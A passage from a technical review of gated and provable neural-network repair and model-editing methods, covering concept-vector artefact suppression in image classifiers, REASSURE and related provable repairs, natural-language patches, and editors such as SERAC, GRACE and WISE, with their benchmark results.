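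Bareeva and colleagues list five conditions, from coarse to fine:

- **Predicted class.** The correction for hurdles runs only if the first pass returns "horse". This needs no new component, just a list of the classes that each artefact favours.
- **Artefact presence.** A detector, such as a linear classifier on the activations, has to find the artefact in the image.
- **Artefact relevance.** The artefact must have contributed to this prediction, which attribution methods estimate by tracing the output back through the network.
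- **Prediction strategy.** The engineer groups images by how the network processes them and marks some groups as undesirable. The correction runs on new images that fall into those groups.
- **Expert judgement.** A specialist inspects heatmaps and other explanations and decides case by case.

If an image shows a horse near a hurdle and the network recognises the horse by its shape, the image meets the first two conditions but not the third. The finer conditions could therefore avoid needless corrections, but they would require more computation or labour and depend on explanations that may be wrong. Bareeva and colleagues tested only predicted class, the feature's presence, and both together.

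### Birds with added objects, and skin lesions

They tested three image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, and always applied the correction after the last convolutional layer. Two of the datasets came from FunnyBirds, a program that assembles artificial birds from parts and places them in 3D scenes.

The first bird dataset had two classes with 5,000 images each. The researchers put a green box into a third of the class 0 images and relabeled those images as class 1. This created a backdoor, meaning that the box makes the network answer "class 1" whatever the bird. The second dataset had ten classes with 1,000 images each. Half of the class 0 images contained between one and ten background objects in a form that never appeared with other classes. Classes 0 to 3 differed only in their beaks, which made the objects an attractive shortcut.

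The third dataset, ISIC2019, contains 25,331 images of skin lesions. In these images, band-aids and skin markers tend to appear with harmless moles, and skin markers and light reflections with benign keratosis, another harmless growth. The researchers also made a test set with a reflection pasted onto every image.

The concept vectors were far from orthogonal to useful features. In ResNet18, clean images of class 1 birds strongly activated the green box direction. The training labels had made the box a sign of class 1, so a late layer may well represent the two similarly. The direction for reflections was also active on pale skin and white patches, which could matter for a diagnosis. In EfficientNet-B0, the direction for one background object had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the mean direction of a bird class whose images never contained that object.

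*Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of how networks suppress overlapping features, calculates how much removing one feature weakens another that overlaps with it. If two unit vectors have a dot product of ρ, projecting out one leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − ρ², or 19 per cent of the original at ρ = 0.90. A different linear map can remove one vector and preserve the other exactly, but it has to amplify part of the activation by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.90 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses such a map to remove the unwanted concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task. This addresses accidental overlap, but not a feature that is necessary for recognizing one class and should be ignored for another.

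### Clean images recover, but the artefact often still works

Each cell of the table gives two accuracies in per cent, first on clean images and then on images with artefacts. For skin lesions, the second number comes from the set with pasted reflections.

| Test and network | No correction | Every image | Predicted class | Presence | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box, ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
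| Green box, VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| Green box, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| Ten objects, ResNet18 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 |
| Ten objects, VGG16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| Ten objects, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |
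| Skin lesions, ResNet18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| Skin lesions, VGG16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Requiring both conditions kept accuracy on clean images within about three percentage points of the original network's in every row. Correcting every image lowered it by at least 15 points in all but one row, and with ten objects to remove, clean accuracy fell to between 3.6 and 10.7 per cent. Making more edits therefore severely reduces accuracy when they all apply to every image, but does much less harm when most images trigger none of them.

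In ResNet18, the unconditional correction scored 100 per cent on images with the green box, but only because it made the network assign every bird to class 0. The test set had 100 birds of each class, and the percentages are consistent with 33 birds in class 0 having the box and 67 not having it. A network that assigns every bird to class 0 gets 67 of the 167 clean birds right, or 40.1 per cent. The class condition didn't help, because it corrected every bird that the network had assigned to class 1. Only the presence condition, alone or in combination, defeated the backdoor and preserved the clean accuracy.

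In VGG16, the unconditional correction had the opposite effect and made the network predict class 1 for every input. With the class condition, the correction applied only to birds the network had already assigned to class 1, and they stayed in class 1. Clean accuracy recovered only because no predictions changed, and the backdoor kept working. The class condition also failed in EfficientNet-B0.

Bareeva and colleagues also measured how much of an attribution heatmap falls on the artefact. With the class condition, this share dropped from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent in VGG16, although the backdoor was as effective as before. A drop in this share is therefore weak evidence that the network's behaviour has improved.

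The test with ten objects is a poor measure of suppression, because every test image with an object belonged to class 0, where the objects indicate the correct class. A network could score 100 per cent whether it ignored the objects or relied on them. In EfficientNet-B0, however, every version of the correction made the network misclassify nearly all of these bird images. Even when the gate opens for the right images, the correction can remove features that the network needs to classify them.

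The skin images provide a more realistic mixture. On images with pasted reflections, the class condition raised accuracy in all three networks, while the presence condition lowered it slightly in ResNet18. In VGG16, the unconditional correction did best, at 56.8 per cent, compared with 27.6 for the presence condition. The detector had scored 93.4 per cent on held-out images but probably missed many of the pasted reflections. On real skin images with artefacts, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 58.9 per cent when the correction required both conditions. Part of that loss comes from giving up a shortcut that usually works in this dataset, but Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can still damage valid features in images that contain the artefact.

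### When the condition itself is wrong

The class condition relies on the output of the uncorrected network, which the artefact may have changed. An artefact that favours "horse" still tends to trigger its own removal, because it pushes the network towards the prediction that activates the correction. But the condition protects only the zebras that the network already recognises. If a zebra stands next to a hurdle and the network calls it a horse, the correction removes the hurdle direction and, with it, some of the information about stripes that could have corrected the mistake.

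An artefact can also mislead a network into predicting a class that isn't listed for that artefact. Networks trained on skin images can treat a band-aid as evidence against melanoma. Bareeva and colleagues link band-aids only to the class of harmless moles, so if a band-aid shifts the prediction from melanoma to benign keratosis, their class condition does not suppress the band-aid feature.

The presence condition avoids this dependence but needs an accurate detector, which is harder to achieve when the artefact is rare. *ICON decomposition* (2026), an audit of shortcuts in image classifiers, counts 184 images with band-aids in ISIC2019. The ResNet18 detector was 95.9 per cent accurate on held-out images. If it were equally accurate on images with and without band-aids, it would find 176 of the 184 and wrongly flag about 1,030 others. Most corrections would be unnecessary, although the gate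 would still avoid correcting about 24,000 clean images.

Detectors can do better than this. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) used concept vectors to rank images by how strongly they showed an artefact. It scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 when every image with the artefact ranks above all the others. For band-aids, the score was at least 0.98 in every layer tested of VGG16 and ResNet50. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, it was 0.16 in an early layer of VGG16 and 0.87 in a later one, so the engineer has to choose the layer carefully.

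The same study tested the conditional correction more fairly by adding an artefact to training images of one class and then to test images of all classes, so that relying on the artefact produced errors. In VGG16, a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view reduced accuracy on skin images from 85 to 25 per cent. The unconditional correction raised accuracy with the circle to 58 per cent but lowered it on clean images to 42 per cent. The conditional correction reached 59 per cent with the circle and 84 per cent without it, so it suppressed the artefact equally well with almost no side effects. Results were similar for gut images with timestamps and X-rays with altered brightness.

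But 59 per cent is still far below 84. Fine-tuning with a penalty for relying on the marked circle reached 73 per cent, and 82 per cent on clean images. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, fine-tuning did better because editing removes a bad strategy without letting the network learn a better one. Making an edit conditional can limit its side effects but does not strengthen a weak correction. In a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, editing raised accuracy on images with the circle only from 27 to 30 per cent, with or without the condition.

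### Cleaner directions as an alternative to a gate

Some of the damage from unconditional correction may come from where and how the engineer applies it. Delzer and Bender did not test the conditional version, but the unconditional one improved average accuracy across groups, defined by class and artefact, in all nine of their tests with correct artefact labels. On synthetic images of squares, this average rose from 51.1 to 78.6 per cent. They searched for the best layer in each case and fine-tuned the later layers after the projection. For the squares, the correction worked best right after the first convolutional layer, and in one test on hair colour it worked worst at the three deepest positions. Bareeva and colleagues' fixed choice of a late layer may therefore have increased the harm. But Delzer and Bender's tasks all had two classes and one artefact, so they contained no third class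 that needed the suppressed feature.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) try to make the concept vectors themselves closer to orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. They compute the vectors together and add a penalty, α‖CCᵀ − I‖², where the rows of C are now the concept vectors and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the vectors are orthogonal and have length one. A very large α would produce orthogonal vectors that no longer represent their concepts, so they monitor how well each vector still separates images with its concept from those without it. On photographs of celebrities, near-perfect orthogonality reduced this separation only slightly on average, though the vector for "young" lost more than the others.

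They then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair, with a timestamp on 40 per cent of the blond images and 0.5 per cent of the others. A white box appeared in half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from every image helped a little when all test images had timestamps, but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Removing the orthogonal vector worked well on both timestamped and clean images, without a gate.

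This supports the view that much of the harm comes from accidental overlap, at least when the engineer can name and label the overlapping concepts. It helps less with unlabelled ones. Making a vector orthogonal also changes only the engineer's description, not the network, so if the timestamp moves activations along a direction shared with another concept, the orthogonal vector leaves that part of the timestamp's effect in place. Even when the engineer isolates stripes cleanly, the network still needs them to recognise zebras.

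Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find directions. Each of their features is inactive on most images, so setting a feature to zero changes only the images where it is active. Joseph and colleagues edited CLIP in this way. *SALVE* (2025) instead adds a fixed combination of feature directions to an image classifier's activations while it runs. This shifts every image's activations by the same amount until the engineer switches it off.

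The gate is only as specific as the feature that opens it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained such features on an aircraft classifier and found that blurring the regions they selected weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions. It also notes that a feature may respond to several unrelated things and depend on context. A feature that responds to both hurdles and zebras would open the gate for both.

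## Repairs that are proved to act only in a chosen region

In this field, a repair is an edit that corrects known mistakes. If a learned feature gates the repair, the repair may also act on inputs that the engineer never considered. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, instead define the gate by exact inequalities, so they can prove where the repair acts. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the output of a small patch network to the original network's output.

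### The linear region around a faulty input

REASSURE works on networks built from ReLU units, which compute σ(z) = max(z, 0), returning their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For each input to the network, some units are on and the others are off. Inputs that share the same on/off pattern form a linear region, in which the network computes a linear function plus a constant. Each unit switches where its input crosses zero, so it contributes one linear inequality, and the region is a convex polytope, A = {x : aᵢx ≤ bᵢ for all i}. REASSURE computes these inequalities from the activations and gradients at the faulty input.

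Next, it looks for a correction p(x) = cx + d such that f(x) + p(x) meets the requirement everywhere in A, where f is the original network. A linear program finds one whose largest absolute value over A is as small as possible. The requirement must consist of linear inequalities, such as "class 3 scores at least as high as every other class".

Adding p to every output would change the network everywhere, so REASSURE builds a support network g to mark the region:

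g(x) = σ(Σᵢ r(bᵢ − aᵢx) − m + 1), where r(s) = σ(γs + 1) − σ(γs).

Here m is the number of inequalities and γ is a sharpness parameter. The function r equals 1 when its inequality holds, decreases linearly as the inequality fails by more, and reaches 0 when it fails by 1/γ or more. So g is 1 throughout A and 0 wherever any inequality fails by at least 1/γ.

A ReLU network cannot multiply p by g exactly, because the product of two linear functions is generally curved. REASSURE gets a similar effect with

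h(x) = σ(p(x) − K(1 − g(x))) − σ(−p(x) − K(1 − g(x))),

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| for every allowed input. Inside A, g is 1 and h equals p. Where g is 0, both terms vanish. On the ramp, the formula shrinks the correction towards zero. The repaired network is f̂ = f + h.

### What the theorems promise

Let Φ be the requirement, meaning the inputs it covers and the outputs it allows. Fu and Li prove that f̂ satisfies Φ (soundness) and that the method always finds a repair (completeness). They also prove that, for large enough γ, the repair is minimal, meaning that any other ReLU network f̃ that is linear on A and satisfies Φ has max |f̃(x) − f(x)| ≥ max |h(x)|. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

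Their locality theorem states that there is a number Γ such that, for every γ ≥ Γ,

- f̂(x) = f(x) on every linear region B that does not touch A (B ∩ A = ∅), and
- if a region C touches A and f satisfies Φ on C, then f̂ also satisfies Φ on C.

The guarantee for several patches follows as a corollary. Once the engineer has patched A, it is a correct region, so a patch for a new region A′ cannot make A incorrect. The theorem gives no bound on the size of Γ, and Fu and Li leave finding one to future work.

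### Two patches on a line

Consider a network that takes one number between 0 and 5:

f(x) = −σ(x) + σ(x − 1) + 4σ(x − 2) − 4σ(x − 3) − σ(x − 4).

Its linear regions are the five intervals between whole numbers. The output is −1 throughout [1, 2] and 3 throughout [3, 4]. Suppose the output should lie between 1 and 2 on both intervals. The smallest corrections are +2 on the first and −1 on the second. For a constant correction p with K = |p|, the patch h is p times g.

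With γ = 10, the first patch adds 2 on [1, 2] and falls to zero at 0.9 and 2.1. The second subtracts 1 on [3, 4] and falls to zero at 2.9 and 4.1. The repaired outputs are 1 and 2, as required. Neither patch reaches the other's interval, which holds for any γ of at least 1.

The repair does change the output in the strips beside each interval. At x = 2.05, the output rises from −0.8 to 0.2, so this input would switch class if the output's sign decided between two classes. The theorem allows this because Φ does not cover [2, 3]. Raising γ to 100 narrows each strip to 0.01, but no finite γ removes it, because the repaired network is continuous.

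If two faulty regions share a boundary, adding both patches, p₁ and p₂, would correct the boundary twice. REASSURE therefore applies p₁ to the two regions together and then p₂ − p₁ to the second, which leaves each region with its own correction. This cannot help when the requirements conflict. For example, if the output had to be at least 1 on [1, 2] and at most −1 on [2, 3], no value at x = 2 could satisfy both.

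Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that REASSURE is unsound when adjacent regions have different requirements, because the output on their common boundary may violate both. REASSURE also fails when two faulty inputs in the same region need incompatible corrections, and the program then returns an incorrect network without reporting the conflict. The guarantee for several patches is therefore safest when the regions share one requirement or do not touch, but in classification, neighbouring regions often need different labels.

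### Almost no side effects

The main alternative with a proof, PRDNN, changes the network's weights. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) splits a network into two copies, one that decides which units are on and one that computes the values. The output then changes in proportion to any change in the weights of one layer of the second copy, so a linear program can find the smallest weight change that corrects every listed input. PRDNN guarantees those corrections but does not limit where else the output changes.

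Fu and Li compared the methods on a handwritten-digit classifier with a test accuracy of 98.0 per cent. Every method corrected all 100 misclassified test images it was given. Test accuracy after the repairs was 99.0 per cent with REASSURE, 96.1 with PRDNN and 81.9 with fine-tuning. Retraining also reached 99.0, but it requires the original training data. The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for REASSURE's gain of one percentage point, and its patches corrected few other digits, if any.

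Another test was to remove 100 planted labels from a digit classifier. REASSURE removed them all, and accuracy stayed at 96.8 per cent. An earlier method that changes the output layer's weights also removed them all but cut accuracy to 5.1 per cent.

The most favourable test used a small aircraft collision-avoidance network with three inputs, the intruder's two position coordinates and its heading. The network was required to advise "strong right" when an intruder was near and approaching from the left. REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 per cent. PRDNN took 26 seconds and left accuracy at 85.6 per cent. The test also covered 79 correct regions from the mirror-image situation, with the intruder on the right. REASSURE broke none of them, while PRDNN broke 8 per cent after repairing 50 regions, though none after repairing all 87. An engineer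 can define the context here with a few inequalities on position and heading, so the region covered by the proof corresponds to a real flight situation.

### Almost no generalisation

Tao and colleagues tested whether repairs carry over to similar inputs. They repaired a digit classifier on 100 images with artificial fog and then tested it on 9,000 other foggy digits. The methods they compared included their own, APRNN, which changes weights without duplicating the network, and a lookup table that stores the right answers for the 100 images. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

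| Method | Lost on clean digits | Gained on other foggy digits | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |
| PRDNN | 2.1 | 23.3 | 187 s |
| APRNN | 1.3 | 31.5 | 5 s |

By these measures, REASSURE did no better than the lookup table. On a larger network, its repair took more than four hours, compared with about six minutes for APRNN and 15 seconds for PRDNN.

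A second test shows how small the linear regions are. The researchers rotated five foggy images of the digit 8 and gave REASSURE 500 faulty regions sampled from blends of the rotated versions. REASSURE's repair did not improve accuracy even on the same five digits rotated in one-degree steps, whereas APRNN gained 52 points from the same 500 examples. REASSURE's patches also increased the network from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and classifying one image took a minute.

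A proof is not necessary for good generalisation either. Sotoudeh and Thakur required a digit classifier to give the right answer at every degree of fog between a clean image and its foggy version, for 100 images. With one choice of layer, the repair raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 46.0 points and lowered it on clean digits by 5.9. Fine-tuning with good settings gained 60.0 points on foggy digits and lost 3.2 on clean ones, but with other settings it lost 31.4 on clean ones. Fine-tuning also gave no guarantee for the degrees of fog between its training samples.

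### Provable repair of transformers

Vision transformers contain smooth nonlinear functions, so they do not divide into linear regions and REASSURE does not apply to them. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, presents PRoViT, which changes only the last layer. The version that best balances the method's aims fine-tunes this layer briefly, then uses a linear program to correct any listed images that the model still misclassifies. The paper's motivating example, a self-driving car that recognises street signs and traffic lights poorly in bad weather, is similar to the snow edit.

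They repaired the last layer of one transformer using 2,000 photographs from four classes, with added fog, frost, snow or brightness. Accuracy on other weather-damaged photographs from those classes rose by 50.0 points, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs did not fall. Fine-tuning every layer raised accuracy on the damaged photographs by 36.2 points but lowered it on the ordinary ones by 81.5. The results depend on the architecture, since the same last-layer repair lowered the accuracy of ResNet152, a convolutional network, by 77.9 points on ordinary photographs.

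The proof covers only the 2,000 listed images. All of them belong to the four repaired classes, so the linear program does not prevent the repaired model from classifying a snowy letterbox as a street sign. The ordinary photographs used to measure side effects would probably not reveal this mistake, because it arises in snow. The test of the snow edit has the same weakness, since few of its images could show harm in another context.

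Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *RepTran*, compared PRoViT with an evolutionary search over a few hundred weights, a method that gives no proof about its repairs. The search corrected 74.7 per cent of the targeted errors on new images. In relative terms, the combined version of PRoViT corrected 5 per cent more errors than the search and broke 20 per cent fewer correct answers on average, but took 51 per cent longer. However, when the paper counted the images that each method alone broke in all five runs, PRoViT had the highest count in five of six groups of tests. The version of PRoViT that uses only the linear program ran out of time on five of nine tests with 200 classes.

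### Why "vehicles on snowy roads" is not a region of pixel space

A linear region is convex, so if it contains two photographs, it also contains every pixel-by-pixel blend of them. An equal blend of a van on one snowy road and a bus on another is a double exposure, not a normal photograph of either, so no single region can match the context "vehicles on snowy roads". A union of regions could come closer, but the engineer would have to find and patch each one, and the experiment with rotated digits suggests there would be many.

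Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a larger region that doesn't depend on the network's linear pieces. They train a separate patch for each repaired image, covering the set of images in which no pixel differs from it by more than a fixed amount. They use formal verification to prove that the repaired network classifies every image in that set correctly, and an indicator switches the patch on inside the set. To make the repair generalise, they also use a heuristic to assign existing patches to images outside every set, which gives up the guarantee that outputs there stay the same.

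A provable scope can be broader when the inputs are meaningful quantities. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing classifiers that treat people differently because of a protected attribute such as gender. The scope of each repair contains every version of a person's record that differs in the protected attributes, and optionally by small amounts in the others. The method computes a box that is certain to contain the features of all these versions and trains the network to shrink it. A solver then adjusts the last layer, using tighter bounds than the box, so that every version in the scope is certain to get the same decision. Across the full datasets, this removed 95.9 per cent of the unfairness on average, compared with 71.4 per cent for the best earlier method. The proof covers only consistency within each scope,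 so the method relies on further training with a small sample of the original data to preserve behaviour elsewhere.

For photographs, the remaining option is to define the region by the features at an intermediate layer, where photographs of different vehicles in snow may lie close together. Fu and Li did this by attaching the patches at the third-to-last hidden layer of a version of AlexNet, an image classifier. Repairing its errors on 50 images lowered its accuracy from 83.1 to 81.3 per cent, compared with a fall to 68.9 per cent with PRDNN and 66.9 per cent with fine-tuning. They did not measure whether the patches also corrected errors on similar photographs.

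The locality guarantee then applies to features instead of pixels. If photographs of a ski slope and a snowy road produce features in the same patched region, both receive the correction, however different they look.

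## Keeping corrections outside the model and deciding when they apply

An engineer may be able to describe a context in a sentence even when they cannot describe it as a region of pixel space. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to correct a text classifier with statements such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". This statement should change how the classifier labels "The tacos were the bomb" but have no effect on a report that police found a bomb in the restaurant. The statements are stored in a list outside the network, so an engineer can add, reword or delete one without training the network further.

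### A correction written as a sentence

Each patch has the form "if c, then q", with a condition c and a consequence q. Write x for the review and f(x) for the original classifier's probabilities of "positive" and "negative". A gate estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition holds for this review. An interpreter reads the review together with the consequence and returns its own probabilities, I(x, q). The patched output is

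g(x, c) I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] f(x).

When the gate returns 0, the output is that of the original classifier. When it returns 1, the interpreter's output replaces it, and values in between blend the two. Some patches, called overrides, specify the label directly, as in "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative", so I(x, q) assigns that label probability 1. Others provide a hint, such as "food is good", which the interpreter has to combine with the rest of the review.

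Murty and colleagues built all three parts on T5-large, a pretrained language model. They trained the classifier on ordinary labelled examples, then trained the gate and interpreter on synthetic sentences generated from a few templates. If the synthetic reviews had called food "yummy" or "greasy", the interpreter could have learned what those words mean and ignored the patch. To prevent this, they used invented words such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meanings changed from one example to the next, so the interpreter could find the meaning only in the patch. They also made the label independent of the consequence, which stopped the interpreter from answering "positive" whenever it read "food is good". Without the invented words, accuracy on tests that depend on the hint fell from 70.6 to 55.6 per cent.

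### Does a patch stay within its condition?

The first tests used short constructed sentences. The patch "If food is described as weird, then label is negative" should change the label for a sentence about a weird pizza, but not for one about a weird waiter or tacos that were "not weird". The patched classifier was right on every sentence of both kinds. The original model, with the patch pasted into its input, gave the intended label on only 68.7 per cent of the sentences that met the condition and kept its old answer on only 63.8 per cent of those that didn't. On a second task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married, the synthetic training alone raised accuracy from 14.5 to 35.8 per cent, and adding patches raised it to 47.2 per cent.

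Real restaurant reviews are a harder test. Murty and colleagues labelled some separately for food and service and applied patches such as "if service is bad, then label is negative". On reviews where the food and service labels differed, the original classifier gave the label the patch specified 52.1 per cent of the time, and the patched classifier did so 79.6 per cent of the time. When the patch's condition was false, 99.4 per cent of the predictions stayed the same.

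The starting figure is close to 50 because a review with good food and bad service can meet the conditions of two patches, one requiring "positive" and the other "negative", and a classifier that gives one label per review can match only one of them. The test therefore measures how well an engineer can steer the classifier, regardless of the reviewer's overall opinion. Under an override patch, the required label has a probability of at least the gate's score, g(x, c), so the classifier can miss that label only if the score is 0.5 or lower. About a fifth of the patches that should have applied did not apply strongly enough, while very few of those that should not have applied changed anything.

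In another test, a handful of patches explained slang such as "bomb" and "dope" and raised accuracy on reviews containing those words from 89.1 to 93.2 per cent. The model also stayed correct on all 67 control sentences, which used the words in their ordinary senses. A search-and-replace rule reached 91.9 per cent on the reviews but only 88.1 per cent on the controls.

Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on both the reviews that mention star ratings and the marriage task. On the slang reviews it needed only 16, but accuracy on the control sentences dropped significantly as the number of examples grew. The comparison counts only labels and leaves out the work of writing the patches. The researchers first read 10 to 20 of the classifier's errors, which takes little effort but still requires someone to work out what went wrong.

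### When two patches fit the same review

When there are several patches, the gate scores each one's condition, and only the patch with the highest score takes effect. For example, the review "The tacos were superb, but the waiter shouted at us" meets the conditions of two override patches, "if food is good, then label is positive" and "if service is bad, then label is negative". If the original classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and the gate scores the two conditions 0.95 and 0.90, only the food patch changes that probability.

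The food patch has the higher score, so it is applied, and the probability of "positive" becomes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.965. The service patch has no influence, although the gate gave it a 90 per cent probability of applying. If a slightly different wording lowered the food score to 0.89, the service patch would be applied instead, and the probability would be 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. The prediction therefore depends on which patch gets the higher gate score, not on whether the service matters more than the food.

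The engineer could write a third patch for good food with bad service, but the gate would have to score it above the other two. A library of seven patches has 21 such pairs. Other patches are useful only in combination. In an example from Murty and colleagues, one patch states that caviar is a kind of food and another that caviar described as overpowering is spoiled. Their rule can never apply both to the same review.

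The rule does help when the gate applies patches too readily. On a harder version of the marriage task, the original model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was 65.5. Six of the seven patches lowered it when applied alone, one of them to 49.4, but all seven together raised it to 72.9. The gate scored patches too high but often ranked them correctly, so a patch that would have been wrongly applied on its own was often passed over for a better match. Even so, when the library changed a prediction, the chosen patch's condition was true only 42.9 per cent of the time. Among the changes that produced the right label, it was true 72.3 per cent of the time, so some of the improvement came from patches whose conditions were false.

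### SERAC, GRACE and WISE

SERAC, an editor for language models by Mitchell and colleagues, divides the work in much the same way. It keeps the edits in a list and leaves the original model unchanged. For each stored edit, a scope classifier estimates the probability that a new query falls within the edit's scope. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a separate small language model answers using the query and the highest-scoring edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

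Each new edit only lengthens SERAC's list, so the result is the same whether the engineer adds edits in a batch or one at a time. Its performance barely changed between one edit and 75, by which point two editors that change weights had almost completely failed. Most of SERAC's errors came from the scope classifier. On the questions about warships and prime ministers, the classifier was right on 85.5 per cent of the difficult inputs inside the scope and 96.7 per cent of those just outside it. On a fact-checking task, it was right on only 70.6 per cent of the difficult inputs outside the scope. When the classifier wrongly applies an edit, the answer is usually wrong, because the small model answered only 4.2 per cent of the hard out-of-scope questions correctly.

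Whether a correction applies can depend on a small difference, such as 105,000 deaths versus 111,000. A classifier that compresses the query and the edit into separate vectors can easily miss such differences. When Mitchell and colleagues used one that reads the two texts together, the share of out-of-scope fact-checking answers that changed fell from 24.7 to 7.4 per cent, but each query required more computation.

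*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) uses distance instead of a classifier to decide when an edit applies. For each edit, GRACE stores a key (the activation entering one layer), a learned value to replace that layer's output, and a radius. If a new input's activation lies within the radius of the nearest key, the layer returns the stored value. Otherwise, the layer works as before. When a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same label, GRACE widens that key's radius to cover the new edit. If the labels differ, GRACE sets the radius of each key to half the distance between them.

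This rule can let one edit undo another, even though no weights change. Suppose activations lie on a line and each new key starts with a radius of 1. The first edit adds a key at 0 with label A. The second edit, at 1.8, also needs label A, so GRACE expands the first key's radius to 2 instead of adding a key. The third edit, at 1.5, needs label B, so GRACE adds a key there and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys. The second edit's input is only 0.3 from the new key, so it now gets label B instead of A.

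Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on a classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, where the rules for assigning topics had changed over the decades. After 381 edits, the classifier was right on 82 per cent of the documents in the editing set, and its accuracy on older documents had fallen from 99 to 81 per cent. Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on all earlier edits scored 83 per cent on the editing set but 67 per cent on the older documents. Giving a GRACE edit a larger starting radius helps it reach rewordings of the same question but also makes it apply to more unrelated inputs.

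Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy one weight matrix of a language model and edit only the copy. If W is the original matrix, W′ the edited copy and k the key for a query, the gate computes

s = ‖(W′ − W)k‖,

which is the size of the change that the edits would make to the layer's output. Above a threshold, the model uses W′, and otherwise W. For a single rank-one edit, s equals the absolute value of the overlap times the length of v∗ − Wk∗. The gate thus supplies the cut-off that the overlap formula lacks. During editing, an extra training term pushes s up for edited queries and down for unrelated text. The threshold is the smallest score among all the edits so far, which means that one edit with a weak score makes the gate more permissive for every query.

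After 1,000 edits to the language model LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE and WISE both left every answer to unrelated questions unchanged. GRACE gave the new answer to 93 per cent of the edited questions but only 8 per cent of their rewordings, while WISE gave it to 77 and 72 per cent. WISE's edits share one matrix, so they can interfere with each other. To limit this, WISE divides the edits into groups, lets each group change a random fraction of the weights and then merges the results, but success on edited questions still fell from 98 per cent after one edit to 77 per cent after 1,000. Without the extra training term for the gate, WISE did seven points better on both edited questions and rewordings, but the share of unrelated answers left unchanged fell from 100 to 72 per cent.

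A version of WISE with several side matrices also has to choose which one to use. After 3,000 edits, its average score across success, generalisation and locality was 73 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when the researchers specified the matrix. Much of the loss therefore came from choosing the wrong matrix when the edit was still stored in another.

The perfect locality scores are less impressive than they look because the test questions came from a different dataset and were unrelated to the edits.

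### Benchmarks in which the edit always applies

In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) asks whether a good gate, the component that decides when an edit applies, can improve an editor's score on common benchmarks. Singh's editor, INLAY, stores each edit as a row in a table. When its gate fires, INLAY raises the model's scores for the words of the stored answer as the model writes. For each of 1,689 queries from three datasets, Singh tried every available action: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved evidence, or ignoring the edits.

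A perfect router, which picks the best action for each query with hindsight, scored 78.74 per cent, the same as a fixed rule that recites the stored answer where possible and otherwise reasons from the evidence. The two also tied in each of the nine combinations of dataset and evidence format. Ignoring the edits gave the right answer on only 19 queries, and at least one other action was also right on each of them.

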